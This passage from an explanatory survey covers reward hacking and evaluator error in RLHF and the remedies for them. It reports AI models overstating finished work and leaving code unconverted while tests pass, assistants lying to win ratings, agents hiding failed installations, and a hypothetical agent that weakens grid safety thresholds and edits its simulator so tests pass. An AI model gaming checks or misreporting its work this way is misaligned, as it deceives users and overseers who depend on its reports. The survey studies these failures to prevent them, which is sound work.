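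*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes a case that lies between the two. Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a code base to asynchronous operation, in which a program can do other work while it waits. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. The code was open to inspection, but someone who saw only the passing tests and the summary would have thought the work was done. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had converted the code base, the model said it had not.

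We can't tell from this case what the model's training rewarded, so it is best to treat test-passing code as mixed. Proxy error is the more likely cause when the cheating is obvious from the code, and missing information is more likely when it isn't.

### Apparent success

Greenblatt argues that many of these behaviors are forms of "apparent-success-seeking." In Greenblatt's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the models oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks that are hard to check with a program. The first model's write-up often misled a second model assigned to review the work. Reviewers did better when Greenblatt told them what type of cheating to look for.

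Greenblatt suspects that the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. If graders can't tell whether such a task was done well, they will reward work that looks finished. The gullible AI reviewers make this plausible, because they had the work in front of them and still accepted misleading descriptions of it. This would be evaluator error, caused partly by missing information and partly by a lack of skill or suspicion. The same behavior could come from proxy error if the graders judged the work well but the reward based on their judgments captured only the appearance of success.

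The evidence is one person's experience with models that newer ones have since replaced. Greenblatt acknowledges using them in unusual ways, often on tasks near the limit of their abilities and with no human involved for long periods. Greenblatt also isn't sure how much of the problem would remain if developers graded every training task perfectly.

Some people who use the same models accept that training caused the behavior but think it looks like habit rather than the pursuit of reward. They argue that a system pursuing approval should write plainer summaries once a user makes clear that inflated ones are unwelcome. Instead, the models readily acknowledge that the user dislikes the behavior and then do it again. On this view, the models repeat phrases and shortcuts that reliably earned reward in training, whether or not they have any effect now.

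Greenblatt's position is closer to this reply than the word "seeking" suggests. Greenblatt attributes most of the behavior to a patchwork of drives and heuristics that did well in training, and doubts that the models have a single coherent goal of appearing successful. However, Smyth and colleagues cite work by Højmark and colleagues which suggests that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe a grader rewards, even when that favors completing a task over honesty. The behavior may therefore come partly from habits learned in training and partly from pursuing what the models believe will be rewarded.

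This dispute is about whether the models learned to pursue approval or learned a habit. Either could result from evaluator error or proxy error in the training reward, so the answer matters more for predicting how a model will respond to a repair. A model that pursues approval might behave better as soon as it believes that someone will read its logs, while a habit would persist until developers trained it away with a corrected reward. Experimenters could test which one a model learned by telling it that a reviewer will see its full record and checking whether its reports become more accurate.

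### The cases compared

| Case | Target | What evaluators could see | What training optimized | Best-fitting cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing boat | Win the race | No evaluator, but the failure was obvious on screen | Game score | Proxy error | High |
| Longer answers | More helpful answers | The full answers, where people did the labeling | Reward models that relied heavily on length | Mainly proxy error | Fairly high |
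| Robot hand | Grasp the object | Video from one angle, with few depth cues | Reward inferred from people's comparisons | Missing information | High |
| False reports of completed work | Do the work and report it accurately | Users usually see the report and not the log; what graders saw in training is mostly unknown | Mostly unknown | Missing information, possibly proxy error or goal misgeneralization | Low to moderate |
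| Sycophancy in general | Accurate, honest answers | The answers, but not always the truth | Reward models fitted to preferences | Evaluator error, possibly increased by proxy error | Moderate |
| GPT-4o update | Helpfulness without flattery | The reply, but not its later effects | Several rewards, including users' thumbs ratings | Evaluator error, from missing facts or a liking for agreement | Moderate |
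| Test-passing code | A program that follows the instructions | Test results, and sometimes the code | Tests passed, where developers train on tests | Proxy error if the fault is plain in the code, missing information if it isn't | Depends on the case |
| Apparent success | Good work on hard-to-check tasks | Finished work and a flattering description of it | Unknown, probably graders' scores | Evaluator error, partly from missing information | Low |

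## Remedies that give evaluators more information

The robot-hand team fixed its problem by adding a few visual cues for depth. Most missing facts are harder to supply. The fact may be an outcome that is still weeks away, or information available only to the system that did the work. When developers can't give evaluators the fact, they can sometimes still adjust the ratings to account for evaluators' wrong assumptions about it.

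### Rating outcomes instead of forecasts

*RLHS* addresses facts that don't exist yet when evaluators give their ratings. It studies assistants that advise a user who then acts on the advice, such as a shopper choosing a television. Let $s$ be the state of the world after the conversation, $z$ the user's state of mind, and $EU(s, z)$ the utility the user can expect from what they go on to do. A user who rates the conversation as soon as it ends reports its foresight value,

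$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big],$$

where $b$ is the user's belief about the world. Hindsight value averages over a different distribution, $P^W$, supplied by a world model, which is a model that simulates what the user's choice leads to:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s, z)\big].$$

The user's state of mind appears in both formulas because it determines what they buy. In the first formula, it also determines how good the purchase seems, so an assistant trained on immediate ratings can get higher ratings by making the user too optimistic. That optimism doesn't inflate hindsight value, provided the world model doesn't take the conversation as input.

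Suppose a shopper insists on 8K resolution and no television in the shop has it. If the assistant claims that one does, the shopper buys it and gives a high rating. The experiments in *RLHS* score true utility as −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. In hindsight, the false claim scores −1 and an honest answer scores 0, so training favors honesty.

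The researchers argue that the simulated outcomes needn't be accurate, because the assistant can't change the world model's errors. But the assistant can still influence which errors affect its reward. If the world model wrongly gives a television a 70% chance of having 8K, persuading the shopper to buy it earns up to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, which is more than the honest answer earns. Training would then teach the assistant to steer shoppers toward products the world model overrates.

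In the experiments, the assistants could see a table of prices and features that the shopper could not. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the shopper, simulated the outcomes and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task. Training assistants on immediate ratings raised simulated satisfaction but lowered true utility to below zero, while training them on hindsight ratings raised both.

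The researchers then recruited 200 people. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on hindsight. Participants had to find a product that met a given requirement. They asked the assistant about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and participants rated the assistant again. Finally, buyers kept or returned the product, and returns counted as regret.

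| Assistant trained on | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The second rating works like the diagnostic test in which the same evaluators receive the missing fact. The first assistant's score fell by more than a point, while the other's barely changed. Before evaluators knew the outcome, they rated the two assistants nearly the same, so collecting more immediate ratings, or fitting an ensemble of reward models to them, would not have shown which assistant was better.

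Hindsight training on shopping also seems to have made the assistant somewhat more accurate on other tasks. It averaged 0.50 on a set of tests for made-up information, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

The shopping task is an easy case because it has one clear requirement and the outcome is known at once. The researchers acknowledge that advice with effects over several stages would need more elaborate simulation. A simulator for career advice would have to predict something like the well-being that Luettgau and colleagues measured weeks later. Hindsight also helps only if the outcome reveals the missing fact. The Claude users who came to believe something false kept giving high ratings, presumably because nothing had happened to correct them.

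### Correcting ratings for what evaluators believed

Developers who can't give evaluators a fact may still know what the evaluators assume about it. Lang and colleagues tested a version of RLHF that uses this knowledge to search for a return function that would lead evaluators with those assumptions to make the choices they made.

In the NumPy example, an evaluator who sees a silent log thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent installed the library and a 10% chance that it never tried. The evaluator values the log at 4.5 points. Standard RLHF gives 4.5 points to both kinds of run. The belief-aware method treats 4.5 as the average of their two values, weighted by those probabilities. It can infer from other logs that not trying is worth 0 points, so a successful installation with a silent log must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5 points, which is correct.

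Lang and colleagues ran both methods on four cases with artificial evaluators.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF selects | Belief-aware training selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% likely to hide a failure | Hiding errors | Hiding errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% likely to hide a failure | Installing openly | Stopping (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% likely to mean success | Stopping | Installing quietly (best) |
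| NumPy, 50% | 10% likely to mean success | Installing with a long log | Installing quietly (best) |

The belief-aware method found the best policy in three of the four cases. It failed in the other because of the ambiguity in the CUDA example, where the comparisons determine only the average value of two kinds of success. The second case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck. The theory predicts only the two NumPy results.

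The experimenters also knew the evaluators' beliefs exactly because they had set them, whereas real beliefs differ from person to person. Lang and colleagues give a guarantee that small mistakes about beliefs do little harm, but it weakens as the beliefs come closer to leaving the return ambiguous.

Lang and Forré make the method less demanding by describing beliefs in terms of features. Let $R_\omega$ be the value the evaluator places on feature $\omega$, $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ the extent to which run $\xi$ has that feature, and $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ the extent to which the evaluator believes it is present after seeing $o$. The true return and the evaluator's rating are then

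$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R_\omega, \qquad G_{\mathcal{O}}(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega.$$

Developers use the ratings and the beliefs to solve for the values $R_\omega$, then apply those values to the features that are really there.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator misses a security vulnerability in some code. To add some numbers, suppose that working code is worth 10 points and a vulnerability subtracts 20. The evaluator gives 10 points to a working program whose vulnerability they overlook and −10 to another whose vulnerability they notice. Developers who know what the evaluator noticed can infer that a vulnerability subtracts 20 points and correct the first program's score to −10. Without the second program, the ratings would contain no information about vulnerabilities, and a reward function that gave the system points for adding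 them would fit equally well.

Evaluators can miss well-hidden instances of a fault, but they have to recognize each kind of fault at least some of the time. More exactly, the return can be inferred if the true features of every possible run can be written as a weighted sum of the features that evaluators believe they see in various observations.

Developers don't have a list of the features evaluators care about. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute set works if it can express everything the true set can and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest using the internal activations of a capable language model. Developers would fit a linear reward to the activations of a model that matches the evaluator's level of understanding, then apply that reward to the capable model's activations as it processes the full run.

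The difficulty is building a model with the evaluator's blind spots. Lang and Forré propose prompting the capable model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, weaker version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and haven't tested it. A model prompted to think like an evaluator might change its answers while its activations still represent the vulnerability.

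The proposal is simpler when evaluators lack access rather than skill. Developers can fit the reward model using only what the evaluators saw, then give it the full record when it scores the system's work. In Lang and colleagues' account of standard RLHF, the reward model receives the full record from the start, so it learns to give hidden failures the credit that evaluators gave to a clean log. Chandna and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in the reading experiment, where the reward model received less information than the evaluators. In both cases, the reward model and the evaluators should have the same information while developers fit the model to the evaluators' judgments.

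### AI assistance for evaluators

Evaluators sometimes need only time or help finding the right source, and an AI model can provide that. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people who checked the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The study's AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, and gave its reasoning and a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, then used the majority verdict as its rating and the share of attempts that agreed with that verdict as its confidence.

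The AI rater was more accurate than people overall, but not on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. It was right on 60.5% of those, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of human raters. Jain and colleagues therefore kept the AI's ratings where it was confident and used human ratings for the rest.

| Source of the ratings | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
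| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with unassisted people on the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| AI rater, with assisted people on the 280 uncertain sentences | 91.3% |

In the last row, people saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of assistance with separate groups of people, and only this one significantly improved individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's undisclosed verdict was right, this assistance raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, people did about as well as without help.

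Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to between 84% and 86% when the AI was right. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help. The gains and losses roughly canceled out. This is a reason to give evaluators facts rather than conclusions, especially when the assistant is a version of the system they are evaluating and may make the same mistakes.

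The quotations no longer made a significant difference in a later round, when people had more practice and were right 82.7% of the time without help. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Practice may explain part of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the assisted ratings came from a later round than the unassisted ones. In the last round, the AI rater combined with unassisted people reached 90.3%.

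Jain and colleagues measured accuracy against labels from more careful human raters. They didn't train a model on the improved ratings, so the study shows that evaluator error can be reduced, but not how much a model trained on the better ratings would improve.

### Critiques and debate

An assistant can also point out faults. Lang and Forré cite a 2022 study in which critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Jain and colleagues describe a more mixed result. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to critique code, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

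An assistant that provides only true facts can still mislead. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which someone must forecast an event with a 10% chance of happening. One fact raises the chance to 40%, and a second lowers it to 20%. The forecaster earns the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome, and rewards the assistant according to how useful its information seems.

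By the paper's formula, a forecaster who learns only the first fact expects to gain 0.31 points from it, while one who learns both expects to gain 0.04. The assistant therefore gets a larger reward for leaving out the second fact, which would have corrected the forecast. The true chance given both facts is 20%, and given that chance, a forecast of 40% scores about 0.05 points worse than the original forecast of 10%, even though the first fact is true.

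Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting evaluators learn more about a piece of information before deciding what it is worth. They show that evaluators must also remember what they learn when they make the original decision. For example, someone choosing dinner might learn that raw legumes are toxic and then, while deciding whether to rely on that warning, learn that boiling removes the toxins. If they forget about the boiling when they choose dinner, they will avoid legumes altogether. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe their version of this scheme for training AI systems as imperfect.

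In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, and each gains by exposing what the other has left out. Khan and colleagues tested this with judges who couldn't read the story the questions were about. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. For language model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

Jain and colleagues found no such benefit. They showed people two AI analyses of the same sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it wasn't. The analyses didn't help when the AI's own verdict was right or hurt when it was wrong, and people may have ignored them. The experiment allowed only one round, so neither side could reply. People could also search the web themselves, whereas Khan's judges depended on the debaters for quotations from the story. Jain and colleagues summarize earlier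 research as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. If so, debate is a remedy for missing facts, and there is less reason to expect it to help evaluators who have the facts but can't follow the reasoning.

### Judging research proposals

Quotations help when someone has already written down the relevant fact, but nobody can look up whether an untried research idea is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge these ideas, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. The correct answer in each pair was the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark kept only judgments they felt strongly about.

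Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with these answers 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model may be only slightly better than chance.

Baig and colleagues built the benchmark to measure progress toward automating safety research, which would require models to evaluate research ideas. A model that agrees with experts so rarely can't yet replace them as an informed evaluator of safety research.

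It is less clear what the models lack. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model wrote little and couldn't search the web. If that is right, the researchers and the model had too little time or information to give a considered opinion. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which experiment would turn out better. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is larger, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but it also relies on human judgments, using conference reviewers' scores for soundness.

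### Reading the system's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This reasoning can give evaluators facts that the finished work leaves out. For example, an agent that hides a failed installation might mention in its reasoning that it is discarding the error messages. An evaluator who reads this no longer has to guess whether a log without errors means the installation succeeded.

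Reading a model's reasoning helps evaluators only if the model writes down the steps that matter, and training can make the written reasoning less reliable. If evaluators read the reasoning and their ratings become part of the reward, the model can learn to make the reasoning look good, as it can with other things evaluators observe. Developers who want to use the reasoning as evidence therefore have a reason to keep it out of the reward.

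### Asking the system what it knows

The agent in the CUDA example knows whether the installation failed, so the most direct remedy would be to ask it. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train an AI system to report what it knows about things that the people asking can't observe. A solution would give evaluators many of the facts that other remedies are meant to reconstruct.

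Friedl, Ward and colleagues state the problem formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most likely. A soccer referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. This difference disappears for a system with enough information and a sufficiently accurate model of the world, because its best guesses are always correct. Rewarding such a system for true answers also rewards it for honest ones.

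Developers can reward true answers only when they can check them. Suppose they train a system to say whether programs are correct, using an engineer's verdicts as feedback. The system might learn to report whether a program is correct, or it might learn to predict the engineer's verdict. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of system an evaluation simulator. The two kinds of system give different answers when a program has a bug too subtle for the engineer to find, and those are the cases where developers most need an honest answer.

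Their first result on this problem (Theorem 5.1) covers evaluators who make mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict. Suppose the engineer always overlooks a certain bug, and 5% of the training programs contain it. An honest system loses the reward on those programs, while an evaluation simulator earns it on all of them. Friedl and colleagues prove that when evaluators make such predictable mistakes, every system that earns the highest possible reward and would keep earning it if conditions changed is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the system can't predict them.

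The impossibility theorem (Theorem 5.2) concerns evaluators who make no mistakes at all during training. It has two conditions:

- The evaluator would make mistakes in some situation that training doesn't include.
- The training method is indifferent between all systems that perform optimally in the training situations.

Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system, because the two give the same answers throughout training and earn the same reward, so the method does not select for the honest one.

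The theorem shows that training based only on a system's behavior can't guarantee its honesty, even with perfect feedback. It doesn't show that such training is likely to produce an evaluation simulator. Real training algorithms find some solutions more easily than others, and might happen to favor honest ones. The condition of indifference excludes such tendencies, so we need experiments to find out whether they help.

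The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that examine the system's internals. Two systems that behave identically in training may represent the world differently, and developers who could read those representations might reward the honest system. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability research, the study of how models work internally, to provide this kind of feedback, but they don't offer a solution themselves. They also assume that the system and its developers represent the world with the same variables. Asking a system about a concept it doesn't have could be even harder.

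The theorem describes a form of goal misgeneralization, so better labels for the training outputs would not fix the failure, and comparing ratings of those outputs would not reveal it. The failure would appear only on questions that the evaluator gets wrong and someone else can answer. Friedl and colleagues therefore recommend testing elicitation methods on models built to contain hidden knowledge, where researchers know the right answer in advance.

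## Remedies that limit overoptimization, and what happens when the remedy does not fit

Giving evaluators more information improves their ratings, but they still can't rate every output, so developers need a reward model. Optimization then favors outputs that the model scores too highly. Developers can limit this by keeping the system close to its starting point, combining several reward models, or collecting new ratings as the system changes, but these remedies don't give evaluators information they lack.

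### KL penalties and early stopping

The most common remedy, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, is already part of the usual objective. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, using an assistant and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence from the starting model, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy score than runs without one, but the gold score was no better. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, which had the same effect on true quality as stopping an unpenalized run early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

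They also point out that PPO has a second penalty, on large changes from a recent version of the model rather than from the starting model. This penalty slowed the growth in divergence from the starting model and seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, but they don't know why.

A strong enough penalty can prevent the gold score from declining during training, but it can also reduce the final score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with open models and deliberately mislabeled 25% of the comparisons, about as often as human labelers disagree. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization under PPO required a penalty weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

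Early stopping also requires developers to know when to stop. They can't judge this from the training reward, which keeps rising, so they need another measure of quality. If they use ratings from uninformed evaluators, they will find the peak of the evaluator reward, which may come long after the target reward has started to fall.

### When a small divergence permits a huge error

The case for a KL penalty is that a model close to the starting model can't do much harm. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this depends on how common extreme errors are. An error $X$ is heavy-tailed, as with a power law, if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential (formally, if $e^{tx}\Pr(X > x)$ grows without limit for every $t > 0$). Otherwise it is light-tailed, as with a normal distribution.

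Suppose the errors on the starting model's outputs follow a standard normal distribution. A model within $K$ nats of the starting model can raise the average error by at most $\sqrt{2K}$, which is small when $K$ is small.

Now suppose that the probability of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$ for $x \ge 1$. The standard deviation is similar, at 0.87, but one output in a billion has an error above 1,000, and such errors average 1,500. Take a model that produces one of these outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the starting model. Its average error is higher by 15, while its divergence is only

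$$0.01 \log\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99 \log 0.99 \approx 0.15 \text{ nats}.$$

A model that looks for even larger errors and produces them less often gets more reward for less divergence.

| Change from the starting model | KL divergence | Rise in average error, heavy tail | Largest possible rise, normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors above 1,000, once in 100 outputs | 0.15 | 15 | 0.55 |
| Errors above 1 million, once in 10,000 outputs | 0.003 | 150 | 0.08 |

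If the errors are unrelated to quality, the outputs in both rows are no better on average than the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that whenever the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, there is a model with an arbitrarily high average reward and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed, a model that close to the starting model can't be much better than it.

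They also prove that if error and quality are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises quality without limit. The result requires independence. In one of their examples, the reward model makes errors only on outputs within one standard deviation of average quality. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet almost all outputs with extreme scores come from this group.

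The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad solutions exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that reward and divergence would both grow. Capping the reward would rule out the problem, but it can introduce another error. For example, if a trading agent's penalty for losses is capped, it has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one when both reach the cap.

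To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored unusually highly. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. These rewards therefore seem light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too, though the search covered only a small part of the possible texts.

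Light tails alone would not explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality were not independent in that case, and that the outputs the reward model overrated tended to be bad. In their theorems, $X$ is the total error, so the results apply equally when the extreme errors come from evaluators.

### Combining reward models

Errors that come from chance in training should differ between reward models, so developers can train several and compare them. Coste and colleagues tested three ways to combine the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of such an ensemble:

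$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{unc}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_i(R_i).$$

The minimum and the variance penalty are pessimistic because they lower an output's score when the models disagree. Suppose four models score an answer at 1 and a fifth, by mistake, at 6, while all five score another answer at 1.5. The disputed answer ranks higher under the mean, 2 to 1.5, but lower under the minimum, 1 to 1.5. It also ranks lower under the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, which reduces its score to 0.

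The minimum or variance of scores across reward models is meaningful only if the scores share a zero point, and the Bradley–Terry loss does not set one for any prompt. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) fix this by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models on the same 46,000 labeled prompts, changing only the random seed. With best-of-n and up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, or about 75% when some data was mislabeled. Combining the five scores pessimistically showed no overoptimization, but averaging them still did with mislabeled data. Under PPO, pessimism only reduced overoptimization. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without visibly reducing quality, whereas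 a single reward model had required a penalty 20 times as strong.

Eisenstein and colleagues obtained less encouraging results with human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fitted five reward models to each. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary outputs, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed about which of 16 answers was best more than half the time. Ensembles from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that shared one. For summaries of Reddit posts, as judged by a larger reward model, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the starting model 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble from five. Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, and most ensembles, including Coste and colleagues', share a single pretrained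 model.

Even the more varied ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. After training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Some summaries doubled in length, while models trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data, where an ensemble tends to underestimate uncertainty.

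The labels don't seem to be the source of the error with lists, since preferred and rejected answers contained them about equally often. Labelers did slightly prefer longer answers, and training greatly amplified that preference. Agreement among reward models therefore doesn't show that a score is right. When the score is wrong, the shared error may come from the evaluators or from the way the models learn.

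Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging reward models works when the models are independent draws from a training process, their scores are bounded, and their expected score equals the gold reward. As the number of models $n$ grows, the gold reward of an assistant trained on their mean score approaches the best achievable value, with a shortfall of at most order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The paper leaves the case where the models share a bias to future work.

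A shared evaluator error breaks the assumption that the models are right on average. Write each model's score as

$$R_i = R^* + b + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $b$ is the evaluators' error and $\varepsilon_i$ is a separate fitting error. Averaging shrinks the fitting errors and leaves $b$ unchanged. Pessimism doesn't help either, because $b$ adds nothing to the disagreement between models.

In the best-of-100 example with a hidden attribute, replacing one reward model with the mean of five cuts the variance of the fitting error to a fifth. If the hidden attribute is independent of what evaluators see, averaging raises the gain in true value from 1.77 to 2.29. If the hidden attribute falls by 1.5 for each unit of the visible attribute, averaging increases the loss in true value from 0.89 to 1.15.

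### New labels on the system's own outputs

In iterated RLHF, developers repeatedly collect comparisons of the current system's outputs, retrain the reward model, and optimize the system again. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the evaluator and a 410-million-parameter assistant. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions. Overoptimization generally decreased from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold model. For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth round in every design.

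Results depend heavily on what developers reuse from earlier rounds of training. Wolf and colleagues got by far the best results by training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds, although this takes more compute with every round. Restarting the assistant from the original model each round was robust but limited how far optimization could go. Assistants that continued from earlier optimized versions often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

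Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe how new labels can make overoptimization worse. The assistant's outputs become training data for the reward model, so the assistant influences its own future reward, and ordinary training ignores this influence. The assistant may exploit a blind spot in the reward model, and retraining on those outputs may then reinforce the error. This is especially likely when the reward model is too simple to represent true quality.

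Gauthier and colleagues prove that an assistant trained with its influence on the reward model in view would maximize a corrected reward,

$$\tilde r(x, y) = r(x, y) + \langle \bar g,\, \mathcal{I}(x, y) \rangle.$$

Here $\mathcal{I}(x, y)$ is the change in the reward model's parameters that would result from giving this output slightly more weight in the training data, and $\bar g$ is the direction in which a parameter change raises the assistant's average reward. If the reward model minimizes squared error, the correction is proportional to the output's label minus its current score. When the output's score tends to rise and fall with the scores of the assistant's other outputs, the correction lowers the reward of overrated outputs and raises that of underrated ones.

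They turn an approximation of this term into a training penalty and report that it prevented the collapse in small simulations and with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The theory assumes that the reward model has a single best fit, nearly reaches it in each round, and is retrained only on the current assistant's outputs. Wolf and colleagues' practice of keeping old comparisons may therefore avoid part of the problem.

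*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes giving the reward model the assistant's internal activations as an additional input. This takes fewer resources and can help the reward model follow changes in the assistant, but it provides no new judgments.

All these methods assume that the labels are correct. If evaluators approve of an answer with made-up statistics, the corrected reward reflects their approval. The robot-hand team kept collecting comparisons throughout training, and its agent still learned to look successful on camera without doing the task. More labels of this kind train the reward model to repeat evaluators' mistakes on the outputs that exploit them.

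### Limiting capability

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that when an objective depends only on outcomes, the practical choice for a sufficiently capable agent is to limit what it can do. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs software for an energy grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. Developers could forbid this exploit, but there are too many others to list.

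Their main theorem gives the least information an objective $\hat r$ must contain about the designer's true preferences $r^*$ to be safe:

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\, D\big(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar V + \tfrac{1}{2}\bar\sigma\big).$$

$V^\dagger$ is the lowest average value that counts as safe. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the value when a capable agent maximizes an objective unrelated to the designer's. $D(p \,\|\, q)$ is the KL divergence between coin tosses with probabilities $p$ and $q$ of heads. $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any single chosen outcome.

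As an invented example, if $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01, then $D$ is about 2.3 bits. If no outcome is attainable with more than a one-in-a-million chance, a safe objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison of two outputs conveys at most one bit, so specifying the objective this way would take at least 2.3 million comparisons. The number is large because the designer can't know in advance which good outcomes will be possible and must in effect rank a long list of alternatives.

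The theorem rests on strong conditions:

- The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and the agent then maximizes it with full knowledge of that environment.
- Which outcomes are possible reveals nothing about which are good.
- The values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution.

The argument for danger also assumes that maximizing an unrelated objective leads to a much worse outcome than acting without any knowledge. Marklund and colleagues compare an untrained robot, which falls over and lies there, with a superintelligent one that rearranges the world to satisfy a random objective.

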